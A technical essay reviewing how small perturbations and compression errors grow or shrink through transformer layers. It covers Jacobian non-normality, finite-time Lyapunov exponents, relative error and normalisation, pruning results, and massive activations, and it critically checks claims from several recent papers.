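A = [0, 2; 0, 0] and B = [0, 0; 2, 0]

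Layer A maps (0, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, 0) to zero. Layer B maps (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to zero. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either layer twice in a row erases every perturbation. But BA multiplies (0, 1) by 4, and 32 alternating layers multiply it by 2³², about 4.3 billion. Both matrices have singular values 2 and 0, so each layer can double a perturbation. The doublings compound only if each layer's output lies along a direction that the next layer stretches. The output of A lies along (1, 0), which B stretches and A erases.

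None of this can happen with normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular. Their singular values are the absolute values of their eigenvalues, so if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size, every layer shrinks every perturbation and so does the whole stack. The Henrici departure measures how far a matrix is from this case:

δ(J) = √(‖J‖_F² − Σ|λ_i|²) / ‖J‖_F

where the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 1 for A. The skip connection of a residual layer adds the identity matrix, which lowers the departure but doesn't remove the effect. I + A has both eigenvalues equal to 1 and still stretches one direction 2.41-fold.

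### From a product of Jacobians to exponents

Let P = J_(L−1) ⋯ J_0 be the product of all the layer Jacobians along one reference trajectory, with singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ …. The finite-time Lyapunov exponents are

λ_i = (1/L) · ln s_i

An exponent of 0.05 over 32 layers means a gain of e^1.6, or about 5. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and notes that the textbook exponent, a limit over infinitely many steps, does not exist for a transformer.

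Multiplying the matrices one after another works poorly. The entries may overflow, and any set of vectors sent through the stack turns towards the most stretched direction until rounding errors hide the differences between them. The standard remedy, which dynamicists have used since around 1980, is to make the vectors perpendicular again after every layer:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store h_0, …, h_(L−1).
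2. Choose k perpendicular starting perturbations of length 1 and put them in the columns of a matrix Q_0.
3. At layer ℓ, compute Z = J_ℓ Q_ℓ with k Jacobian-vector products.
4. Split Z into Q_(ℓ+1) R_(ℓ+1), where Q_(ℓ+1) again has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R_(ℓ+1) has zeros below its diagonal. To do this, subtract from each column its components along the earlier columns, then rescale it.
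5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R_(ℓ+1) to a running total, one total per column.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 up to the last layer and divide the totals by L.

On a long trajectory, these averages converge to the exponents for almost any starting vectors, but over a few dozen layers they still depend on the starting vectors. For example, when (1, 1)/√2 passes through A and then B, the first gain is only √2, because A erases half of the squared length. The average logarithmic growth over the two layers is therefore 0.52 instead of ln 2 = 0.69. After 32 alternating layers it rises to 0.68, because the initial loss is averaged over more layers.

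The underestimate is larger in higher dimensions. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. If the largest exponent belongs to that direction, the random start lowers the measured log growth by ln 64 ≈ 4.2 in total, or 0.13 per layer over 32 layers, which is more than many of the effects one might want to measure. One can correct for this by sending the final vectors back through the transposed Jacobians, again making them perpendicular at each layer, and repeating both passes until the starting vectors settle on the most stretched directions. With a full set of starting vectors, it is simpler to compute the singular values of R_L ⋯ R_1, which are exactly those of P.

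### Order, chaos and the boundaries between classes

Researchers followed small perturbations through depth before there were transformers. Farid credits Poole and colleagues (2016) with showing that wide, fully connected networks with random weights have two phases. Let σ_w² be the variance of the weights, scaled for width, φ the activation function, G a standard Gaussian variable and Q* the value at which the mean squared input to a neuron settles. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation by

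χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√Q* · G)²]

Nearby inputs converge with depth if χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). For the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, the slope φ′ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so χ = σ_w²/2. Over 32 layers, a perturbation shrinks to 19% of its length when σ_w² = 1.8 and grows 4.6-fold when σ_w² = 2.2. Schoenholz and colleagues found that signals travel deeper as χ approaches 1, and that very deep networks of this kind train only near that point.

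χ averages over directions, though. At χ = 1 a ReLU layer removes about half of all directions outright and stretches the rest to make up for it. Later work asked for more, namely that all singular values of the network's Jacobian lie close to 1. According to Farid, networks with this property train faster, and the approach allowed convolutional networks of 10,000 layers to train.

For trained networks, Farid points to Storm and colleagues, who computed finite-time exponents of small fully connected classifiers and found that ridges of large exponents in input space separate the classes. One should expect this, because two inputs on either side of a boundary start close together and must end up far apart. The rule x + 0.2(x − x³) from the discussion of local contraction has such a ridge. A state that starts at 0, between the two destinations −1 and 1, has an exponent of ln 1.2 = 0.18 per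 layer. For a start at 0.1, the exponent over 32 layers is −0.22. So a positive exponent can be a sign that the network is separating two classes.

### The Jacobians of Llama, OLMo and Gemma

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobians of every layer of three language models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. They used the last token's activations from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. For OLMo, they repeated the work at three stages of pretraining, starting with random weights, to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

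These Jacobians leave out effects between tokens because the researchers fed the last token's vector into an isolated copy of each layer, as if the prompt had only one token. The token therefore attends only to itself. In the real forward pass, it also attends to earlier tokens, and perturbing its vector changes its attention weights on them. The isolated layer omits this effect, and its MLP block also receives a different input.

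The study computed the last token's Jacobian without the rest of the prompt, so its result is the exact derivative of a different computation from the one the layer performs in context. An exact Jacobian of the last token's path requires running the layer with the rest of the prompt in place. It can still track changes at the last token alone, because a change there can't spread to earlier positions. Nobody has yet shown how much including the rest of the prompt would change the results.

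Within these limits, the study finds a clear trend with depth. In Llama, the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 near the end. A second measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and about 0.016 for random subspaces of this size (0.025 in Gemma). The table gives mean self-alignment over the early, middle and late layers, and the effective rank of the product of all layers.

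| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Effective rank of the full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | about 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | about 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

Beyond the first few layers, untrained OLMo's Jacobians are nearly symmetric because its blocks change their input only slightly, which leaves each Jacobian close to the identity matrix. Training makes the early and middle layers more non-normal and changes the late ones less. The late layers look closer to normal mainly because the skip connection adds an identity matrix that outweighs the blocks' own contribution, which is non-normal at every depth. When the researchers subtracted the identity from Llama's Jacobians, the self-alignment of the remainder stayed below about 0.2 throughout, and its Frobenius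 norm fell with depth from 96% of the full Jacobian's to 52%.

The paper calls the early layers near-pure rotators, which is confusing because a pure rotation preserves every length and is a normal matrix, with a Henrici departure of 0. Llama's early layers have a departure of about 0.9, and their largest singular value is roughly a million times their smallest. The paper also stresses that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs in all the models and layers, but this is not evidence that the models have learned rotations. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

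### What an effective rank of seven means

To see how all the layers act together, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians and computed the effective rank of the product:

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = s_i² / Σ_j s_j²

If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is m. For Llama, the result is 6.7, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* concludes that, of 4,096 input directions, "only about seven survive end-to-end".

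That conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula squares the gains and a few large ones can outweigh the rest. Suppose a stack multiplies one direction by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 at their original size. That direction then accounts for 99.6% of the sum of squares, and the effective rank is 1.06, even though the stack has erased nothing. The measured 6.7 shows that a few directions dominate the response to a random perturbation. To show that the others die out, one would have to count the singular values above a stated threshold, such as the level below which a perturbation is lost in the model's rounding errors.

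For Llama and OLMo, the calculation couldn't provide such a count anyway. To save computation, it kept only the 512 leading directions of the product and dropped the other 3,584. This also caps the effective rank at 512. The cap hardly matters for a value of 6.7, but the figure of 326 for untrained OLMo may be far too low. The paper reports that the effective rank falls by two orders of magnitude during training, but it compares the full product of the trained model with a single layer of the untrained one, whose effective rank is about 4,006. Between full products, the effective rank falls from 326 to 42, about eightfold, and possibly more without the cap. Training clearly concentrates the response. The paper also treats the effective rank as an upper limit on the number of independent features that a forward pass can carry from input to output, but this doesn't follow, because a feature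 can get through with a gain of 1.

The researchers then tested whether non-normality causes the concentration. Any square matrix has a Schur form,

J_ℓ = Q(Λ + N)Q*

in which Q is a change to perpendicular axes, Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, and N has entries only above the diagonal. J_ℓ is normal exactly when N is zero. For the matrix A above, Λ is zero and N is all there is. They multiplied N by a factor c in every layer, leaving Q and Λ alone, and computed the effective rank of the product again.

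| Model | N removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The trained values differ slightly from the earlier ones, most for OLMo, because the two calculations build the product from opposite ends. The factor c makes almost no difference in untrained OLMo.

The researchers ran two controls to find what causes the concentration. When they replaced N with random numbers of the same total size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the size of the non-normal part isn't the cause. When they kept N but gave each layer random axes, the effective rank was 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo. The triangular shape of N therefore accounts for most of the concentration in Llama, while in OLMo the axes of different layers also have to fit together, as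 those of A and B do.

The test supports a large role for non-normality. The eigenvalues may also matter, because Llama without any non-normality still has an effective rank of only 45, about 1% of the available dimensions. The normal matrix that remains at c = 0 also depends on the order in which the software lists the eigenvalues, so the test is worth repeating with another order.

### Pythia over the course of training

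Farid's experiment on Pythia includes effects between tokens because he treats each layer as a map on the whole residual stream of a 16-token context. He used eleven training checkpoints of the 6-layer Pythia-70M and six of the 12-layer Pythia-160M. For each layer, he estimated the largest singular value σ_ℓ by power iteration and averaged the results over eight prompts.

He also corrected for the fact that the residual stream itself grows from layer to layer. His relative exponent for a layer is

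ln σ_ℓ − ln(‖h_(ℓ+1)‖ / ‖h_ℓ‖)

If a layer doubles both the perturbation and the activations, the uncorrected value is ln 2 but the relative exponent is zero, because the perturbation is still the same fraction of the activations. Summing the corrections over all layers cancels the intermediate norms and leaves only ln(‖h_L‖/‖h_0‖).

| | Pythia-70M, start | Pythia-70M, end | Pythia-160M, start | Pythia-160M, end |
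|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of single layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack (uncorrected) | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Before training, the layer exponents of both models fall with depth, from about 1.2 in the first layer to 0.53 and 0.39 in the last. Training makes every layer more expansive. In an average layer of Pythia-160M, the most stretched perturbation grows 1.8 times as fast as the activations before training and 8.8 times as fast afterwards. The deepest layers of Pythia-70M become less expansive before they become more so, and the mean layer exponent is still rising at the last checkpoint. The exponent of the whole stack changes much less, and in Pythia-70M it settles within the first 3% of training.

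The coherence κ is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest gain divided by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' largest gains. If each layer's most stretched output lay along the direction that the next layer stretches most, κ would be 1. Farid interprets the fall in κ as a loss of alignment between the expanding directions of consecutive layers.

But κ can fall without any change in alignment. Consider a network of six layers, where each layer multiplies a different coordinate of the perturbation by s > 2 and doubles the rest. The six special directions are perpendicular for every s, but κ falls from 0.58 at s = 4 to 0.42 at s = 10. Larger outliers in each layer are therefore enough to lower κ, and the single-layer exponents show that the outliers did get larger.

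*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* measures alignment directly, although on other models and without the effects between tokens. It compares the 64 directions that a layer writes to most strongly with the 64 that the next layer stretches most. In OLMo the overlap does not drop with training and if anything rises slightly, from 0.016, exactly the level of chance, to 0.032. In trained Llama it is 0.016. However, an average over 64 directions can hide the effect of a single one. One direction that all layers shared perfectly would add only 1/64 to the score, about the size of the rise in OLMo, but could greatly affect the largest gain.

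The exponents in the second row of the Pythia table are not corrected for the growth of the activations. Without this correction, the largest gain of the whole stack rises from about 220 to 1,050 during training in Pythia-160M. Farid's averages allow a rough correction. Dividing the whole-stack exponent by κ gives the mean uncorrected exponent of a single layer, and the difference between this and the first row is the growth of the activations per layer. Subtracting that growth leaves a whole-stack exponent of about 0.3 for Pythia-70M before training and between 0.2 and 0.4 afterwards, allowing for rounding. For Pythia-160M, it is about 0.17 before and between 0.03 and 0.2 afterwards. There is therefore no sign that training made either model as a whole more sensitive relative to the size of its activations. The evidence covers only two small models and short prompts, and Farid leaves open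 whether the pattern holds in larger models.

### The Jacobian lens and the trouble with averages

Interpretability researchers have also started to use Jacobians. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses them to translate an activation in the middle of a model into words. It takes the derivative of the final-layer vector at a later position t + τ with respect to the layer-ℓ vector at position t. Averaging this derivative over many texts and over the lags τ = 1, …, H gives one matrix J_H for each layer. The lens multiplies an activation by its layer's matrix and feeds the result to the model's output step, which assigns a score to every token.

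Each derivative in the average is a finite-time Jacobian over L − ℓ layers, so one might expect the lens to pick out the directions with the largest exponents. Ostrow and colleagues show that growth is only part of it. For an input direction v of length 1,

‖J_H v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the response, which reflects growth across layers. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence ρ_τ is high if the responses at different later positions point the same way, and the context coherence ρ_c is high if the responses in different texts point the same way.

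Suppose a push along v moves the output by 10 units, in one direction in half of all texts and in the opposite direction in the other half. Then a(v) is 10 but ρ_c(v) is zero, so the lens would rank v below a direction with a consistent gain of 2. Similarly, a response that changes sign from one token to the next cancels over an even number of lags. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that detect responses oscillating at a chosen rate by multiplying the term for each lag by a rotating factor.

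They tested the theory on an artificial task in which hidden states step around a ring and a model has to predict the next symbol. They correctly predicted the order in which the lens would rank the directions, both for the optimal predictor and for a small transformer. Their evidence for large models is less direct. In four open language models, the singular values of the averaged Jacobian differ visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

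This last result also matters for the Llama, OLMo and Gemma study, where the eigenvalues, the self-alignment and the Schur test all come from matrices averaged over 1,000 passages. If a layer amplifies different directions on different prompts, the average shows only the amplification that the prompts share. The average can also have eigenvalues that no individual Jacobian has. For example, the average of A and B is the symmetric matrix [0, 1; 1, 0], with eigenvalues 1 and −1, even though A and B are as far from normal as a matrix can be.

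### A "quasi-Lyapunov" exponent

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* that language models are chaotic systems, and suggest that their ability to reason comes from this chaos. Their quasi-Lyapunov exponent starts from a sound definition. They perturb the state at layer m, measure the resulting difference at layer n, and divide the logarithm of the ratio of the second size to the first by n − m. For a very small perturbation, this is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent in one direction.

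The experiment measures only how changing a single number in one token's vector affects the output one layer later. Li and colleagues ran the prompt "Cats are animals" through a Qwen language model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. At layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, they changed the number by 0.01 in one version and by 1% of its value in another. They compared the outputs entry by entry and labelled an entry divergent if it changed by more than the original number had. Most entries were convergent in the shallower layers, and many were divergent in the deeper ones.

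These labels are a poor guide to whether the perturbation as a whole grows or shrinks. If each of a token's 5,120 numbers changes by a tenth of the push, every entry counts as convergent, but the perturbation has grown to √5120 · 0.1 ≈ 7 times its original length. The perturbation may therefore not be shrinking in the shallow layers where the study reports convergence. A divergent entry does prove growth, but only over one layer and for one direction. The study also doesn't correct for the growth of the activations, which by its own measurements is about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. Chaos in the usual sense requires nearby trajectories to keep separating over a long time while staying in a bounded region, and the experiment tests neither condition.

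As further evidence, the paper reports that accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions dropped by more than 20% when the smallest 5% of the numbers in every layer's output were set to zero. This test introduces a new disturbance at each of 40 layers, not a small change in the initial state. As the scalar example with a = 0.9 showed, such disturbances add up even in a system where each of them dies out, so a drop in accuracy would not be surprising in a stable model.

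### Size, prompt and choice of norm

Even a carefully computed exponent holds only for very small perturbations. For the rule x + 0.2(x − x³) and a start at 0.1, the exponent of −0.22 corresponds to a gain of 0.0008 over 32 layers. This gain predicts that a perturbation of −0.2 will produce a final difference of about 0.00015. The actual difference is close to 2, because the perturbation sends the state toward −1 instead of 1. The exponent is computed from derivatives along the unperturbed path, so it doesn't measure how far that path is from the boundary between the two outcomes. Finding that distance requires testing perturbations of realistic size.

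The exponent also depends on which layers it covers. On the same path, small perturbations grow 4.3-fold over the first 11 layers and shrink only after that. Measuring only the first 11 layers would give an exponent of 0.13, and the system would seem expansive. For a language model, the layers measured should match the question, for example from the layer where someone adds a steering vector to the layer where a probe reads the activations. A mean over eight prompts can also hide a few on which the model is very sensitive.

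Over L layers, the exponents also depend on the norm, whereas over infinitely many steps they are the same in any fixed norm. Measuring perturbations with the matrices Θ_ℓ from the definition of contraction can shift the largest exponent by up to ln(M/m)/L in either direction. With M/m = 8 and 32 layers, the shift can reach 0.065, enough to turn growth of 6% per layer into slight decay. Dividing perturbations by the size of the activations is a change of norm of this kind, and it lowers the exponent by 0.14 in a residual stream that grows 100-fold over 32 layers.

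## Relative error, normalisation and the growth of activations

Whether a perturbation grows or shrinks between layers can depend on whether it is measured absolutely, relative to the size of the activation, or after normalisation. Suppose an activation h has length 10, and a perturbation e of length 1 points in the same direction. One layer later, the activation has length 20, and the perturbation has length 1.5 and is at a right angle to it. The absolute error ‖e‖ has grown by half, while the relative error ‖e‖/‖h‖ has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. Ignoring mean subtraction, normalisation keeps only a vector's direction, so the difference between the normalised original and perturbed states has risen from zero to about 7.5% of their length.

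Whether relative or absolute error matters depends on what uses the activations. In the standard Pre-LN arrangement, every block works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the model normalises once more before it scores the next token. Both the blocks and the final scores therefore depend on the stream's direction but not its length. A probe trained on raw activations, however, responds to absolute changes.

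### What layer normalisation removes

Let x be one token's vector of d numbers, **1** the vector of ones, and c what remains of x after subtracting the mean of its entries. The standard deviation of the entries is σ = ‖c‖/√d, so the normalised vector is

x̂ = c/σ = √d · c/‖c‖

and always has length √d. Now add a small perturbation e to x. Subtracting the mean turns e into e − (**1**ᵀe/d)**1**, and the length of c changes by cᵀe/‖c‖ to first order. The quotient rule then gives

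J_LN e = (1/σ) · [e − (**1**ᵀe/d)**1** − (cᵀe/‖c‖²)c]

or, as a matrix, J_LN = (1/σ)(I − **11**ᵀ/d − x̂x̂ᵀ/d). The trained scale multiplies each entry afterwards, and the trained shift drops out.

The bracket removes the part of e that shifts all entries equally and the part that changes the length of c. The rest of e is multiplied by 1/σ. Many newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean, so it removes only the component of e along x.

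For random noise, the deletion is negligible. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 768 numbers per token, it removes on average 2/768 of the noise's squared length. The factor 1/σ matters much more. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Abhinaba Basu, 2026; not the Basu who trained networks as Lyapunov functions) lists a σ of 0.17 at this model's first layer and 7.96 at its last. The first normalisation therefore enlarges a perturbation about sixfold, and the last shrinks it about eightfold.

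In a Pre-LN model, however, normalisation acts on the input to each block and not on the residual stream. The Jacobian of one block with its skip connection is I + G · J_LN, where G is the block's derivative with respect to its normalised input. The identity term carries all of the error e forward, including the components that J_LN removes. As σ grows, G · J_LN tends to shrink, so the block responds less to the error, but e stays in the residual stream almost unchanged.

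A component deleted by one normalisation can still affect a later block. With RMSNorm, doubling the state (10, 0) to (20, 0) doesn't change the next block's output, which might be (0, 10) in either case. But after the addition, the states (10, 10) and (20, 10) point 18 degrees apart, and the following block will respond to that difference. Early transformers normalised after the addition instead (Post-LN), so in those models J_LN acts on the whole state.

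### Relative error as a Lyapunov candidate

Basu wanted to know why the errors from compressing a transformer don't build up out of control, and tracked the squared relative error

V_ℓ = ‖e_ℓ‖² / ‖h_ℓ‖²

The hoped-for inequality is the familiar V_(ℓ+1) ≤ ρ_ℓ V_ℓ + c_ℓ, with ρ_ℓ below 1 and c_ℓ for the new error that a layer adds. If no new error enters, the ratio splits into two measurable parts:

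ρ_ℓ = V_(ℓ+1)/V_ℓ = β²/α², with β = ‖e_(ℓ+1)‖/‖e_ℓ‖ and α = ‖h_(ℓ+1)‖/‖h_ℓ‖

V falls whenever the activations grow faster than the error. Basu reports that the activations of GPT-2 Small grow about 102-fold over its 12 layers. V could therefore fall ten-thousandfold without the error shrinking.

Basu measured the ratios by adding perturbations of four sizes, from 0.001 to 0.1, to the embeddings and tracking V through the layers. The paper reports the split at five layers of GPT-2 Small. The table shows these values converted from squared lengths to lengths.

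| Layer | Activation grows by (α) | Error grows by (β) | Relative error multiplied by (√ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 2.15 | 1.68 | 0.78 |

Layer 0 reduces the relative error more than any other layer, but it also increases the absolute error the most. The squared length of the activations rises 123-fold and the squared relative error falls to a quarter (ρ = 0.25), so the squared length of the error rises about 31-fold. For example, an error of 0.01 on an activation of length 1 becomes an error of 0.055 on an activation of length 11.1, which is 5.5 times as large but half as large relative to the activation. Only layer 1 of the five reduces the absolute error. Across all five layers, the absolute error grows about tenfold while the relative error falls to 24% of its starting value.

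Basu accordingly attributes the contraction to the growth of the residual stream rather than to normalisation. That seems right, but such growth can lower V without correcting any error. For example, a layer might add the same vector to every prompt's activation, perpendicular to the activation and ten times as long. The perturbation would pass through unchanged, but V would fall 101-fold. The difference between any two prompts would also pass through unchanged and shrink by the same factor relative to the activations, so the ratio of signal to noise wouldn't change. Evidence of error correction would require noise to shrink faster than the differences between prompts, and Basu doesn't report that comparison.

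### The factor of 23 and the machine-checked proofs

All 11 transitions between layers of GPT-2 Small contract, with a worst ratio of 0.96. Basu claims that this makes the error bound 23 times tighter than the linear bound n·c, which adds up the largest possible disturbance c from each of n layers. A worst ratio of 0.96 can't produce that gain, because over 11 transitions it gives a geometric bound of 9.04c, about a fifth smaller than the linear bound of 11c.

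Using each layer's own ratio tightens the bound more. With the five published ratios, and 0.96 for the seven layers without one, the disturbances of 12 layers add up to at most 4.9c instead of 12c. But no set of ratios could make the bound 23 times tighter. The last layer's disturbance always counts in full, so the bound is at least c and can be at most 12 times tighter than 12c.

The paper doesn't show how it derived 23, but the number may instead come from multiplying the same 12 ratios. Their product is 0.043, so V for a single perturbation at the embedding falls at least 23-fold by the end of the network. If so, the number describes how one initial perturbation fades, not how errors from many compressed layers accumulate.

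The paper's first version also contains ten theorems checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They cover less than one might expect:

- The theorem on accumulated error states that c(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ) ≤ c/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.96, the right-hand side is 25c, more than twice the linear bound it was meant to improve on.
- Another theorem states that (β/α)² is below 1 when β is smaller than α.
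- The bounds on individual matrices say that removing part of a matrix changes its output by at most the norm of the removed part times the length of the input. Basu found no violation in over 14,040 configurations, but this follows from the definition of the norm, so a violation would have revealed a bug or a rounding problem.

The tenth theorem comes closest to proving contraction. Let g be the length of a block's output relative to h, θ the angle between them, and K a bound on how strongly the block amplifies errors. If

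1 + 2g·cos θ + g² > (1 + K)²

then V falls. The left side is just α², so at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small the condition requires K to be below about 10, and at layer 1 below 0.15. Basu measured worst-case gains of 300 to 13,000 for the blocks. With those values the condition fails at every layer. The observed contraction is therefore a measurement on particular perturbations, and nobody has proved it for complete layers with their attention weights and activation functions.

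### Pruning as a counterexample

Basu then compared the ratios with the effect of removing half of a model's weights. The test covers two sizes of GPT-2, Mistral-7B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and Liquid AI's LFM2-2.6B, a hybrid with 22 convolutional layers and 8 attention layers. Basu measured the ratios using perturbations of size 0.01 on 512 tokens of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always chooses between 26 equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 26.

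| Model | Transitions that contract | Worst ρ | Perplexity before | Perplexity after pruning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 26.5 | 3,197 | 120-fold |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 19.9 | 2,437 | 122-fold |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 34.2 | 248 | 7-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 6.3 | 71 | 11-fold |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 10.4 | 445,497 | 42,922-fold |

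GPT-2 Small contracts the relative error at every transition, but pruning severely degrades its performance. LFM2 is the most robust to pruning, even though it amplifies the relative error at a third of its transitions. Basu concludes that contraction is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The table supports the claim of necessity only if contraction means a net fall in V over the whole network, because the two most robust models both have many layers that fail to contract.

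One reason for the mismatch is that the experiment measures ρ_ℓ, while pruning mostly changes c_ℓ. A pruned model makes a new error in every layer, and the size of these errors depends on which weights are removed. Wanda normally scores each weight by its size times the typical size of the activation it multiplies, but the pruning behind the table used a simplified version that ignores the activations. On a short text, removing half of GPT-2 Small's weights without regard to activations raised its perplexity from 15.7 to 406.7, while removing half with proper Wanda raised it only to 34.6. The intact model's ρ_ℓ are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

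The location of the damage also contradicts the relative-error account. Basu compressed only the input projection of layer 0's MLP block in GPT-2 Small, keeping 5% of its weights and reducing it to rank 32. Perplexity rose from 23 to 459,927. With half the weights and rank 256, it rose only to 36. By the measured ratios, the later layers should reduce the V of an error made there by a further factor of at least 5.8.

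Basu turns the ratios into an error budget for each layer, defined as 1 divided by the product of all later ratios. A layer with a large budget should tolerate compression well, because the layers after it suppress its errors. Early layers have the largest budgets but are damaged most, and the rank correlation between budget and damage across layers is 0.85. Basu counts this as support, but a measure of tolerance should correlate negatively with damage.

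To cover all five models, Basu proposes a Compression Fragility Index that combines instability with width:

f · L · max(0, ln ρ_max) + C/d

Here f is the fraction of layers that amplify, ρ_max is the worst ratio, and C is a constant of about 2,000, fitted to the data. The index ranks the five models correctly, but this is weak evidence with so few models and a free constant. For a sixth model, TinyLlama-1.1B, the paper gives an index of 1.48, which predicts that it would be the most robust of all, but it came third, with a 58-fold increase. The printed formula and inputs give 2.70 instead, which would predict fourth place.

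### Why a small error can ruin the output

V weights errors in all directions equally, but some directions affect the output more than others. A model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of the normalised final vector and that token's output vector. The gap between two candidates' scores therefore depends only on the normalised vector's component along u, the difference between their output vectors. With 4,096 numbers per token, the normalised vector has length 64 (ignoring the trained scale), so a relative error of 1% (V = 0.0001) has length 0.64. Suppose that u has length 3. An error pointing along u then changes the gap by 1.92, which multiplies the odds between the two tokens by 6.8. An error of the same length in a random direction has the same V but typically changes the gap by about 0.03.

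There is no reason to expect random noise at the embedding to line up with such directions, but pruning errors depend on the weights and activations, so they may do so on token after token. Perplexity also averages over tokens on a logarithmic scale, so a 120-fold rise means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell 120-fold. A few tokens with enormous errors can account for much of that fall while the average V stays small.

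### How fast activations can grow

V depends on the growth of the activations. Kan and colleagues analyse this growth by treating training as an optimal control problem, in which each layer's update steers the state towards an end point that minimises the loss. Under Pre-LN, the best update at a layer maximises a linear function of the update. This function has no maximum if the update can have any length, so the problem has solutions with arbitrarily large updates.

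Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this problem but still permits rapid growth. For n tokens, the mean absolute entry of the final state then satisfies

mean|h_L| ≤ (1 + C)^L · ‖h_0‖/√(nd)

where C now depends on the strength of the penalty. This is an upper limit and not a prediction. In a trained GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, Kan and colleagues found slower growth than the limit allows.

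Peri-LN, the arrangement in Gemma 3 that also normalises each block's output, has a much lower limit. The normalised output lies on an ellipsoid that the trained scale and shift determine, so a block can add only a bounded amount. If s is the largest trained scale plus the largest trained shift, then

mean|h_L| ≤ ‖h_0‖/√(nd) + 2Ls

because each layer contains two blocks.

These limits constrain how much V can contract through activation growth alone. If every layer passes a perturbation on unchanged and the activations grow by 5% per layer, the relative error falls by 4.8% at every layer. If the activations instead grow linearly, gaining their initial length at each layer, the relative error halves at the first layer but falls by only 3% at the 32nd. With Peri-LN, growth alone therefore cannot sustain a fixed rate of contraction over unlimited depth. Over 32 layers, though, the linear growth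 reduces the relative error to 3% of its initial value, while growth of 5% per layer reduces it only to 21%.

Kan and colleagues also trained two Pre-LN versions of GPT-2 XL, one of which multiplied every update by 0.1. The scaling slowed the growth of the activations considerably, but both versions reached a perplexity of 19.14. Models that predict text equally well can therefore differ greatly in activation growth, and so in the denominator of V.

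Their bound on differences between inputs is less useful here because it can't show that a small perturbation stays small. It limits how far apart two collections of prompts can end up under Peri-LN, but it contains a term that increases with depth even when the two collections are identical.

### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few entries supply nearly all of the denominator of the relative error. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a middle-layer state of LLaMA2-7B with about 40,000 entries. The four largest had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The sizes reported at lower ranks imply that these four entries made up at least 96% of the state's squared length. The four entries were in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

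This makes relative error over the whole state nearly insensitive to errors in the other tokens. The four entries alone have a combined length of 3,184. If an ordinary token's 4,096 entries each have size 0.4, twice the median, its vector has length 26. Setting that vector to zero would give a relative error of only 0.8%, even if it belonged to the last token, from which the model predicts the next word.

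The large entries vary more than that without harm. The largest has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, which is over 4% of the length of the whole state. When Sun and colleagues replaced the four entries with their average values at the layer where they first appear, perplexity stayed at 5.47. When they set the entries to zero, perplexity became too large to compute. They conclude that the entries act as constants the model needs, like the bias terms in an ordinary layer.

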